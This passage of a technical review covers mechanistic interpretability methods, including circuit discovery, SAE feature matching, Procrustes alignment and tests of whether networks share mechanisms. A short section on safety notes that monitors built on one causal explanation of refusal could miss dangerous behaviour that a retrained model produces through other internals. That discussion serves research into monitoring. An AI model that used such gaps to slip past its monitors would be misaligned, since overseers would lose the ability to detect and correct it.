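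Training ends when small changes to the weights no longer reduce the loss much. One such change is to shrink a layer's output weights slightly and adjust its bias, which moves the layer's output slightly towards its average. The slope of the loss in that direction is therefore close to zero, even if removing the layer's whole contribution would ruin the model. Suppose the loss is $(a-3)^2$ and training has set $a$ to 3. The slope at 3 is zero, so attribution patching predicts that setting $a$ to 0 will have no effect, but the loss rises by 9.

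Integrated gradients gives the right answer here because it adds up the slope along the whole path:

$$\int_0^1 \nabla_a M(a + t\delta)\cdot\delta \; dt = M(a+\delta) - M(a).$$

The right-hand side is the effect of the ablation, so McCann's correlation of 0.98 between integrated gradients and the measured effects is nearly guaranteed by construction. It compares each effect with a 32-step approximation of the same effect, which, as McCann acknowledges, tests the arithmetic and not anyone's understanding of the network. Using integrated gradients here also saves no computation, since one run with the layer ablated gives the exact answer. EAP-IG does save computation, because it scores all edges from the same few runs, but the equation then no longer guarantees the score of any single edge.

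The correlation of 0.05 is weak evidence, because with only six layers the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.8 and 0.8. The tiny size of the predictions is more convincing. The explanation also depends on using the training loss as the score. Most circuit studies use something else, such as the difference between the scores of two answers, and its slope need not be near zero.

Results elsewhere are mixed. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two kinds of patching in two robot-control models and found no significant correlation between their results in one of them ($r = 0.089$). *FlyHack* (2026) compared attribution with the measured effect of every single connection in models of a fly's visual system. Attribution generally ranked the important connections highly whichever replacement value it assumed, but the sizes of its estimates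 were meaningful only for the type of ablation they assumed. Slopes are therefore useful for making a shortlist, which the researcher should then test by ablation.

### Different circuits, same computation

Exact measurements don't guarantee a unique circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether different ACDC circuits reflect different mechanisms. In their copying task, each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model had to produce the target. The five conditions differed only in how common the words were in the pretraining data. Four conditions each used one frequency band, and a control drew from all four. The researchers ran ACDC three times per condition, on fresh prompts, in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

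The overlap between circuits initially suggested that they were specialised, but it was not enough to conclude that the model copies rare words by a different mechanism. In every model, two circuits from the same band shared more edges than two from different bands. In the largest model, an average of only 27% of a circuit's edges appeared in all five conditions.

But ACDC's circuits varied almost as much within a frequency band as between bands. In the largest model, circuits from the same band shared an average of 38.5% of their combined edges, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. Nearly all of the variation would have appeared without any change in word frequency.

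To find out whether the remaining difference mattered, they started with the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges found in only one. They then compared how much the added edges helped in that condition and in the others:

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain in the other conditions}}{\text{gain in the edges' own condition}}.$$

The result would be close to 0 for edges that help only in their own condition and close to 1 for edges that help equally in every condition. It was 0.81 in the smallest model and 0.97 in the largest, so edges that seemed specific to rare words were almost as useful for common ones. The researchers call this mismatch phantom specialisation.

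The edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14% to 71% of a full circuit's accuracy. Adding the edges found in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. The first set did badly because it left out any edge that was missing from even one condition. If a network has two interchangeable edges and ACDC sometimes keeps one and sometimes the other, neither will be in every circuit.

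Interchange interventions, which don't depend on ACDC, led to the same conclusion. Makou and colleagues replaced the residual stream at the last token with its state on another prompt and checked whether the model produced the other prompt's target word. The four larger models did so at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same whether or not the two prompts came from the same band.

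Some results were less consistent. Edges from one condition kept an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points in that condition. The advantage disappeared under zero ablation, but that method reduced the larger models almost to chance, so an advantage would have been hard to detect. In the largest model, circuits found on common words were only 71.7% accurate on rare ones, while circuits found on rare words were 92.1% accurate on common ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Overall, the results are good evidence for a shared copying mechanism, but in the largest model one circuit cannot always replace another.

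Source-level scoring, which many studies use, would have hidden much of this. It keeps all the outgoing edges of any component that has at least one selected edge, so the circuit benefits from edges that the algorithm did not select. Edge-level scoring keeps only the selected edges. For the edges common to all five conditions, accuracy was higher under source-level scoring than under edge-level scoring by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest, where it rose from about 12% to about 97%.

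The method found no specialisation, but it might have been unable to detect any, so the researchers added a positive control. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the first token, the model had to either copy a word from the prompt or give an answer memorised in training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating attention heads damaged copying but not recall, and ablating MLP blocks damaged recall but not copying, so the two rules depended on different parts of those models.

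ACDC found the difference in all six. Repeated circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their edges, while circuits for different rules shared 21%. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct. It would still miss a difference between two features inside one attention head, because it treats the head as a single unit.

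### One task, several mechanisms

Phantom specialisation is a reason to doubt that different circuits mean different mechanisms. The opposite mistake is also possible, since a single circuit can contain several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, measure the faithfulness of a circuit as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)},$$

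where $m$ is the difference between the scores of the right and wrong answers, $G$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. A circuit that matches the full model scores 1.

They ran EAP-IG on Llama 3.1 8B with two unrelated tasks. One was addition, and the other was recalling what a particular box contained after a prompt that listed several objects and the box each was in.

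| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixed prompts scored well on both tasks. It shared 15% of its edges with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the box circuit and 28% with both. The faithfulness scores alone would have given a researcher no reason to suspect that it combined two mechanisms.

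Similarly, a circuit that works on one version of a task can fail on another. Rai and co-authors created 32 variants of four standard tasks by changing their wording, complexity or subject matter, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first item in a list of boxes scored 0.93 on that task but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth item.

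The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. One-way transfer is harder to interpret, because one variant may use everything the other uses plus something extra. Their allowance for chance is also incomplete, because they resampled the prompts used to score each circuit but didn't search for the circuits again on new prompts. Circuits found on different prompts varied a great deal in Makou and colleagues' experiments.

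These results are compatible with phantom specialisation. Makou and colleagues changed only the frequency of the words, which did not require a different computation, whereas an eighth item may well require a step that a first item does not. In both studies, the number of shared edges was a poor guide to whether circuits transferred. Rai and colleagues found a median overlap of 54% for pairs that transferred both ways and 45% for pairs that transferred in neither direction, while Makou and colleagues saw broad transfer at 37%. Someone who suspects that a model refuses weapons requests and self-harm requests by different mechanisms should find a circuit for each kind of request and test it on the other kind, because pooling the requests would produce one circuit either way.

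If the relevant groups of prompts are unknown, clustering can produce candidates. Rai and colleagues cluster prompts by which edges have high attribution scores, then find a circuit for each cluster. They treat the clusters as hypotheses about different mechanisms, which still need a transfer test.

### Making the selection stable

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Maxime Méloux and co-authors, 2025) treats a circuit as a statistical estimate. Each edge has a true average importance over all the prompts that could elicit the behaviour. Researchers estimate this average from a sample of prompts, then use a selection rule with its own settings to choose which edges belong to the circuit. The result therefore depends on the prompts, how they are corrupted and the cut-off, as well as on the model. Paraphrasing the prompts can markedly change a circuit found with EAP-IG,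 but studies rarely report how much their circuits vary.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a remedy with a mathematical guarantee. They delete each prompt in the dataset with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, run any circuit-finding method on the remainder, and repeat this 1,000 times. An edge goes into the certified circuit if the method selects it in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, and stays out if the method rejects it that often. Otherwise the procedure abstains, which also leaves the edge out. With 99.9% confidence, these decisions about an edge would stay the same after any $r$ additions, deletions or substitutions of prompts, where

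$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor.$$

With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, the guarantee covers a single change. To cover five changes at the same $\tau$, the procedure must delete about 90% of the prompts in every run, so it needs a large dataset.

The certified circuits were smaller and at least as accurate. When the task was to complete "Mary and John went to the shop" in GPT-2, the certified version of an EAP-IG circuit had 58% fewer edges and was still 100% accurate. On a harder version with unfamiliar prompts, accuracy rose from 85% to 91%.

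The guarantee covers small changes to one dataset, not a switch to a new kind of prompt. It also doesn't show that the mechanism is unique. If two edges are interchangeable and the method always picks the first, the procedure certifies the first and certifies the second as unnecessary. If the method picks each half the time, the procedure abstains on both, although the network needs one or the other. The same weakness made Makou and colleagues' strict core perform so badly. A lower threshold, such as a simple majority, loses fewer interchangeable edges but weakens the guarantee from Anani and colleagues' formula.

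### Every explanation of a very small network

Sampling cannot be the whole problem if rival explanations remain after someone has tested every possible circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, did this with a network small enough to search completely. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler steps, including these two:

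$$(A \text{ OR } B) \text{ AND NOT } (A \text{ AND } B) \qquad\quad (A \text{ AND NOT } B) \text{ OR } (B \text{ AND NOT } A)$$

The researchers first found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then interpreted each circuit by listing every logical operation consistent with each neuron's activations, and found an average of about 536 complete interpretations per circuit.

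A single neuron can have several interpretations because there are different ways to divide its activations. Suppose a neuron computes $A + B$, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron represents $A \text{ OR } B$ if values above 0.5 count as true, and $A \text{ AND } B$ if only values above 1.5 do. Researchers can sometimes use an intervention to tell which reading is correct. If the OR reading is correct, changing the value from 1 to 2 should make no difference to the rest of the network.

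However, interventions did not always distinguish between explanations. The researchers also started from the two algorithms above and searched for places where the network might implement them. They found 159 alignments with 100% interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. Together with the interpreted circuits, these alignments give more than 45,000 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons, and most of these explanations are incompatible with one another.

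Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced these numbers, presumably because it left less spare capacity, but the effect levelled off after four operations. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment.

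A careful study would face less uncertainty than these totals suggest. The test for circuits checked only whether each one worked alone. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring a reason for leaving out the other neurons. Some of the competing explanations may also be true together, since a network can compute XOR twice in different places. One could check this by ablating one circuit and seeing whether the other still works. In Makou and colleagues' language models, removing the edges of a circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of 75 cases and to less than half a percent in the rest. No second route could perform the task alone, so the different circuits must have depended on something in common.

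### Maps that fit any algorithm to any network

The search through tiny networks allowed only simple ways of translating activations into variables. With enough freedom in the translation, the number of rival explanations has no limit. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies the alignment map, the function that converts a network's hidden state into coordinates that a researcher can swap. Distributed alignment search uses a rotation for this map, and the paper examines what happens if the map can be any reversible function.

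They prove that any algorithm for a task then counts as a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task, if four further conditions hold. It must be possible to list the inputs, as it is for text. Different inputs must produce different hidden states. For each possible output, every layer must have some state that leads to it. The steps of the algorithm must fit into the order of the network's layers.

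The theorem holds because the map can carry out the algorithm itself, whether or not the network does. Every input has its own hidden state, so the map can identify the input from the state and compute the algorithm's variables. After a swap, the map has to convert the new values back into a hidden state, and this can be any state that leads to the output the algorithm predicts. The third condition ensures that such a state exists.

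Such maps can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained neural networks as maps and scored them on held-out examples of the Mary-and-John task. Their algorithm had a single variable, the order of the names. Interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even on Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Pythia-410M started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map scored nearly 100% both before and after that point. Linear maps came close to 100% only when the model was fully trained. The results did not always match the theorem. In a small network that compared pairs of objects, no map could align a variable for the identity of the first object, probably because the maps were too small.

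Sutter and colleagues agree that researchers can avoid this problem by allowing only linear maps. But this restriction assumes that networks store information along straight directions, and there is evidence that they store some concepts in other ways. The map has to be flexible enough to capture the real mechanism, but not so flexible that it fits one the network doesn't have, and there is no accepted theory of how flexible that is. An earlier debate about probes, which can also learn a property themselves instead of finding it in the network, ended without a solution.

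Researchers can still run the same search on an untrained network as a useful control, and they can report how the score rises as the map becomes more flexible. This objection applies less to a refusal direction computed by subtracting two averages, because the researcher can choose little besides the layer and the token.

### Do rival explanations matter for safety?

A broader argument from multiple realizability, made on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, is that explaining a model's current mechanisms in detail gives limited assurance about future models. The reasoning is that a model is dangerous because of what it does, and many internal arrangements can produce the same behaviour. A causal explanation describes one of them. After retraining, or in a new setting, the same dangerous behaviour could come from an arrangement that the explanation doesn't cover,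 and a monitor built on that explanation could miss it.

The argument is a good reason not to assume that an explanation will carry over. It is a weaker objection to causal explanation in general, because explanations can be coarse. Suppose refusal depends on the position $V$ along one direction, and a retrained model computes $V$ with different heads. An explanation based on the old heads would fail, but one based only on $V$ would still be correct. Multiple realizability means $V$ could stop mattering after retraining, but only experiments on retrained models can show whether it does.

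Non-identifiability is a separate problem because it casts doubt on the explanation of the original model. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts what the model will do and lets people control it. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Critics of distributed alignment search have objected that its swaps might work through normally dormant pathways. Its defenders have replied that, even if they do, the explanation still predicts the model's behaviour and can be used to control it.

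This reply is convincing only for the inputs and interventions that someone has tested. The two formulations of mechanics give the same predictions for every experiment, but two explanations of a network may give the same predictions for the test prompts and different ones for a jailbreak. They may also imply different edits. If one explanation says the neuron that computes $A + B$ represents OR and another says it represents AND, they give different predictions for what happens when someone changes its value from 1 to 2.

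Safety researchers therefore need to look for cases where the remaining explanations make different predictions, but they don't need to narrow the explanations down to one. Whether a disagreement matters depends on what the explanation is for. Suppose several circuits for refusal contain different edges, but all run through $V$ and predict the same response when $V$ changes, including on new jailbreaks. Someone monitoring $V$ can ignore the different edges, but they matter to someone who plans to delete an attention head, because only some of the circuits may include that head.

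## Deciding whether two networks use the same mechanism

Two models may both compute the position $V$ along a refusal direction but use different heads to do it. Their mechanisms are different if "mechanism" means those heads, but may be the same if it means $V$ and its effect on the response. Anyone who claims that two models use the same mechanism therefore has to specify the level at which they are the same, such as the heads or the variable the heads compute.

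| Level | Two networks match if | Usual measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The same numbered components and edges produce the behaviour | Overlap of circuits |
| Features | They represent the same concepts | Matching of learned features |
| Geometry | A change of coordinates turns one network's activations into the other's | Procrustes alignment |
| Algorithm | The same high-level causal model describes both | Interchange interventions in each network, or congruity |
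| Response to intervention | The same change has the same effect in both | Ablating corresponding parts, or transplanting activations |

Trott divides the question differently, into five axes of correspondence. The idea comes from neuroscience, where no two brains have the same cells but researchers still identify the same cell types in both. Components of two models can correspond in these ways:

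- functional: they do the same job, so that removing them has similar effects
- developmental: they appear at a similar point in training
- positional: they sit at a similar depth, in absolute terms or relative to the number of layers
- relational: they connect to other components in a similar way
- configurational: they have a similar geometric arrangement in the space of weights or activations

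Trott thinks only the functional axis is strictly necessary. The others help describe the extent of a similarity, and agreement on several of them makes it more credible that two circuits are the same. Induction heads do well on the first four axes.

To try out the axes, Trott studied heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, in nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. These heads appeared at about the same time in every model, after roughly 1,000 training steps (2 billion tokens). Their position varied more. In the smallest model, the strongest such head was in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. The curves of attention against training time had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of one size and 0.95 between sizes. These correlations are weaker evidence of similarity than they appear, since any two curves that start low,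 rise once and level off will correlate strongly. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so the study doesn't establish that they do the same job.

### Overlap of circuits

The usual measure of overlap between two sets of edges $A$ and $B$ is the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both divided by the number in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

An overlap of 30% means little without a chance baseline. If each circuit is a random selection containing a share $p$ of the network's edges, an edge is in both with probability $p^2$ and in at least one with probability $2p - p^2$. The expected overlap is then about

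$$\frac{p^2}{2p-p^2} = \frac{p}{2-p}.$$

Two random circuits that each contain 5% of a network's edges overlap by 2.6% on average, but if each contains half of the edges, they overlap by 33%. This baseline is too easy to beat, because circuit-finding methods may favour certain kinds of edge, such as those leading directly to the output. A stricter baseline uses random circuits with the same number of edges between each pair of layers as the circuits being compared. Researchers also need to know how much overlap to expect when the mechanism is the same, which they can estimate by repeating the search on the same network with new prompts. In the copying experiments described earlier, circuits from such repeated searches overlapped by only 38.5%.

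The index can fail completely between separate pretraining runs because head numbers are arbitrary. The 16 heads in a layer have about 21 trillion possible orderings, and the network computes the same thing under all of them. A network and its reordered copy therefore use the same mechanism, yet their circuits could overlap no more than chance. Pairing heads by what they do before comparing the circuits fixes this. Pairing itself raises the overlap because it selects the best match, so the random circuits in the baseline have to go through the same pairing.

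Comparing weights directly also counts differences in parts of the network that don't affect behaviour. In one of McCann's small bracket transformers, two of the eight heads did almost nothing, and removing either one raised the loss by less than 0.0001. Their weights were still about as large as those of useful heads, and they differed a great deal between seeds because nothing in training made them similar. These two heads therefore accounted for much of the measured difference between the networks.

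### Matching learned features

Comparing features avoids the numbering of heads. Researchers usually find the features with a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that they train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = \sum_i z_i d_i + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder computes each feature's activity $z_i$, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of these values to zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction $d_i$ by its activity and adds the results. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\|h - \hat h\|^2$, sometimes with a penalty for using too many features. A typical SAE on GPT-2 has 16,384 features, of which 64 are active on any one token.

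The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) have no natural order, so researchers have to pair them up before comparing two SAEs. They compute the cosine similarity between each decoder direction in one SAE and each in the other, then use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same MLP block of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and varying only the SAEs' initial weights. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. By this standard, the SAEs shared 42% of their features. For larger SAEs on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia block, about 35% of the features in any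 one of them appeared in none of the others, and some of those features had clear interpretations.

Both SAEs in each of these pairs were trained on the same network, so a difference in mechanism can't explain their disagreement. If 58% of features have no match even within one network, a 58% failure rate between two separately trained networks is no evidence that the networks differ. As with circuits, a study comparing two networks should also report how well the method matches one network with itself.

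The features that don't reappear from one SAE to the next seem to matter less than their number suggests. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappeared. The average rate was about 75%, but most features reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. Removing a set of stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words. Their directions differed between SAEs but lay in much the same subspace, just as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane.

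Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that language models have a fixed set of basic features, and that larger SAEs recover more of them, starting with the most common. They tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. When they used principal component analysis, an older way of finding directions, at most 15% of the directions were shared, and usually almost none.

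These results are easier to reconcile than the titles suggest, because Peng and colleagues also found in their experiments that common features were more stable, and Barez and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the wider literature. This complicates safety research, since a feature for an unusual kind of harmful request is rare in ordinary text and so may well be one of the less stable ones.

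Much also depends on what counts as a match. The cosine between decoder directions shows whether two features write in the same direction, but not whether they are active on the same inputs. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define a separate activation similarity,

$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j z_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[z_k^2]}},$$

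and prove that either similarity can be 1 while the other is 0, even if both SAEs reconstruct every activation perfectly. For example, two features could have the same direction, with one active only on English requests and the other only on French ones. In practice the two measures do come apart. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) trained one type of SAE on the image model CLIP with different seeds, and its results show an average cosine of 0.69 between matched directions but a correlation of only 0.28 between their activities.

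A third similarity compares what happens to the output when a researcher removes each feature. If the later layers respond linearly, with a matrix $J$ that converts a change in the activations to a change in the output, Suvorikova and colleagues show that

$$\text{causal similarity} = \rho_{jk} \times \cos(Jd_j, Jd_k).$$

Two features that are never active together have a causal similarity of zero, even if their directions are identical. Perpendicular directions can have the same effect, because $J$ may map both to the same change in the output. The causal measure is the relevant one for refusal, but decoder cosine is more common because it needs only the weights.

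### Procrustes alignment

Decoder cosines between separately pretrained networks raise another difficulty. Since a network's behaviour doesn't depend on how its residual stream is rotated, two networks could have the same features in different coordinates. Orthogonal Procrustes alignment looks for the rotation that undoes this. Run both networks on the same $n$ tokens, subtract each network's average activation, and stack the results in two $n \times d$ matrices, $A$ and $B$. The best rotation (or reflection) is

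$$R = \arg\min_{O^\top O = I} \|BO - A\|_F,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It has an exact solution. Write $B^\top A$ as its singular value decomposition $U\Sigma W^\top$. Then $R = UW^\top$.

Here is an example with four tokens and two dimensions, in which network B's activations are those of network A turned anticlockwise by 90°:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0\\ 0 & 1\\ -2 & 0\\ 0 & -1\end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2\\ -1 & 0\\ 0 & -2\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \quad B^\top A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -2\\ 8 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

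The singular values are 8 and 2, and dividing them out leaves

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $B$ by $R$ gives $A$. Suppose network A's refusal direction is $(1, 0)$. The first token's position along this direction is 2 in network A but 0 in network B. After the rotation, it is 2 in both. In B's original coordinates, the corresponding direction is $(0, 1)$, which has a cosine of zero with A's direction even though the two have the same function. Researchers have used this kind of alignment to compare refusal directions across pretraining runs.

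Procrustes always returns a rotation, even for two networks with nothing in common, so the error that remains on new inputs is the measure of how well they match. A small overall error can still hide a poor match in some directions. In the example, the first coordinate of $A$ accounts for 80% of the variance, so a map that got only that coordinate right would already have a fairly small error. If refusal depends on a direction with little variance, a researcher has to check the alignment of that direction separately.

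### One rotation between nine Pythia models

McCann applied the method to nine Pythia-70M models trained with different seeds. An SAE trained on one model's residual stream reconstructed the other models' activations poorly. Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for always predicting the average activation, and negative for anything worse. Averaged over models, it ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 depending on the layer, and was negative from the third layer onwards. After a single rotation of the activations, explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

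Within one training run, an SAE transferred between step 3,000 and step 143,000 also scored higher with a rotation (0.73) than without one (−0.86). This rotation was much smaller than the rotation between seeds. Based on the distances McCann reports, the average cosine between a direction and its rotated version is about 0.72 between the two checkpoints and almost exactly zero between seeds.

This is strong evidence against moving an SAE between separately pretrained models without aligning them first, but weaker evidence that the models have the same features. In the small bracket transformers, McCann also fed the SAE random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. The SAE reconstructed the noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98, only slightly below the 0.98 to 0.99 for the rotated activations of other seeds. So most of the recovery could come from matching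 the mean and covariance of the activations.

Comparing the activity of individual features is a harder test. On the same text, a feature's activity in two Pythia models had an average correlation of 0.01 to 0.08 before the rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. Between 15% and 51% of features reached a correlation of 0.5. The rotation greatly improves the match but leaves most of the variation in individual features unexplained.

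McCann goes further and argues that the rotation between seeds is a uniformly random one. Its distance from the identity matrix is 31.99, where a random rotation in 512 dimensions should give 32.00. The match sounds remarkable, but

$$\|R - I\|_F^2 = 2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R),$$

so it shows only that the diagonal entries of $R$ add up to roughly zero. The rotation in the two-dimensional example passes too, with a distance of exactly $\sqrt{2 \cdot 2} = 2$. McCann's second test compares the eigenvalues of $R$ with those of random rotations and finds no difference. A matrix that simply moves every coordinate one place along would pass both tests, because its diagonal is zero and its eigenvalues are evenly spaced around a circle. McCann separately rules out matrices that only reorder coordinates, but not every other structured matrix. In a forum post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*,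 McCann names this as the claim most in need of scrutiny. Little of practical importance hangs on it, since a rotation that is large and unknown causes the same trouble whether or not it is random.

### Why the decoder directions match

SAEs trained separately on each Pythia model had closely matching decoder directions, which is hard to reconcile with McCann's other results. In the middle layers, at least 99% of features matched a feature in the other SAE with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and each feature's highest cosine similarity averaged 0.91 to 0.93.

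If a random rotation separated the models, their SAE decoder directions should not match. Each SAE had 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, and a randomly rotated direction typically has a cosine of about 0.16 with its nearest neighbour among that many unrelated directions. McCann's explanation is that the decoders agree and only the encoders depend on the rotated coordinates. But a decoder has to rebuild the activations in its own network's coordinates. If B's activations are A's turned by 90°, the decoder directions that add up to them must also turn by 90°.

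A more likely explanation is that the SAEs started from the same random weights. Feature 7 would then start with the same direction in every SAE, and if training barely moved it, it would still match at the end, whatever it had come to represent. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection had the same initialisation seed, and they suspect this produced another group's good matches between features of neighbouring layers. McCann doesn't say how the SAEs were initialised. Anyone with the code could settle this by retraining them with different seeds and measuring how far each decoder direction moved from its starting point.

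Until someone does, the 98% or 99% figures are not evidence that separately trained models share features. The findings that direct transfer fails and that transfer recovers after a rotation don't depend on those figures.

McCann says these figures reproduce the standard evidence for universal features, and that comparisons between models rely almost entirely on decoder cosines. But at least one of the cited studies, *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), pairs features by how their activity correlates. The exception is its average cosine of 0.9, which comes from two SAEs trained on the same one-layer model, where no rotation is possible.

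### Whether the same intervention has the same effect

A researcher can test correspondence more directly by transplanting activations. Run network A on a source prompt and take its state $a$ at some layer. Convert the state to B's coordinates,

$$b = (a - \bar a)R^\top + \bar b,$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the average activations of the two networks. Then run B on a base prompt with $b$ in place of its own state. The result to compare it with is an ordinary interchange intervention, in which B receives its own state from the same source prompt. If both swaps change B's response in the same way, A's state does the same job in B. Between two fine-tunes of one model the coordinates are already close, and researchers have transplanted single attention heads without any conversion.

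A successful transplant at a late layer is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because the state there largely determines the next token and the transplant may carry over the answer instead of the mechanism that produced it. Transplanting only the state's position along one direction is more informative. The map between the networks can also create a false match. Sutter and colleagues' work on alignment maps showed that a flexible enough map can carry out the task itself, so it's safer to use a rotation and fit it on ordinary text instead of the prompts that test the behaviour.

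McCann tried something close to this with steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its output. McCann built three vectors on one Pythia model, for sentiment, names and the size of numbers, and added them to the other models without rotating them. They changed the output 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the original model. McCann calls this inverted transfer, but the experiments measured KL divergence, which gives the size of a change and not its direction. A random rotation would also leave a vector roughly perpendicular to the intended one rather than reverse it. The vectors more probably pushed the other models into states they never normally reach, which made their output erratic. McCann's abstract says that rotating steering vectors makes them transfer, but the experiments tested only unrotated vectors, and the forum post lists the improvement from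 rotation as a prediction.

McCann compared how networks respond to ablation by aligning the weights of four retrained bracket transformers with those of the original, then removing ten components from each network, one at a time. The effects in the retrained networks had correlations of 0.52 to 0.69 with those in the original, although all five networks gave almost identical outputs and shared their input and output weights. Correlations over ten components are imprecise, but all four are far below the 0.99 that McCann had set in advance as the standard for a match. So networks can agree in behaviour, and in geometry after a rotation, while depending on their components to different degrees.

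### Comparing algorithms without stating them

Two networks with different components and features may still carry out the same algorithm. If we know the algorithm, we can write it as a high-level causal model and test it on both networks, but for most behaviours nobody knows the algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to compare two networks' algorithms without specifying either one.

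They call a high-level causal model of a network an interpretation, and any circuit that it correctly describes an implementation. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. This definition compares whole sets of circuits because, as the XOR experiments showed, one circuit can have many interpretations and one interpretation many circuits. For approximate equivalence they use the Hausdorff distance between the two sets $S_1$ and $S_2$:

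$$d_{\text{interp}} = \max\Big\{\sup_{F \in S_1}\inf_{G \in S_2} d(F,G),\ \sup_{G \in S_2}\inf_{F \in S_1} d(F,G)\Big\}.$$

The distance between two sets of implementations is the largest distance from any implementation in either set to its nearest neighbour in the other. For the sets of numbers {0, 1} and {1, 4}, this distance is 3, because 4 is 3 away from 1, its nearest neighbour in the other set.

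Nobody can list every implementation, so the algorithm, called Congruity, works with samples:

1. For each network, make a variant by altering or ablating components outside the circuit for the task. Since those components don't matter to the behaviour, the variant should have the same interpretation.
2. Check whether the variant's activations are closer to those of its own parent than to those of the other network. The distance is the error left when a linear map predicts one network's activations from the other's, in both directions, so a rotation alone makes no difference.
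3. Repeat this $n$ times for both networks, and let $s$ be the number of the $2n$ comparisons in which the variant is closer to its parent.
4. Report $1 - |s/n - 1|$.

If the networks are indistinguishable, the variant is closer to its parent half the time, so $s = n$ and the score is 1. If the variant is always closer to its parent, $s = 2n$ and the score is 0. If there are ten rounds and the variant is closer to its parent in 13 of the 20 comparisons, the score is 0.7.

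Sun and Toneva first tested this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count duplicates. They turned each algorithm into a transformer and generated 100 variants of it with different weights and architectures. Variants of the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the two groups, so the score also reflected broader similarities between algorithms.

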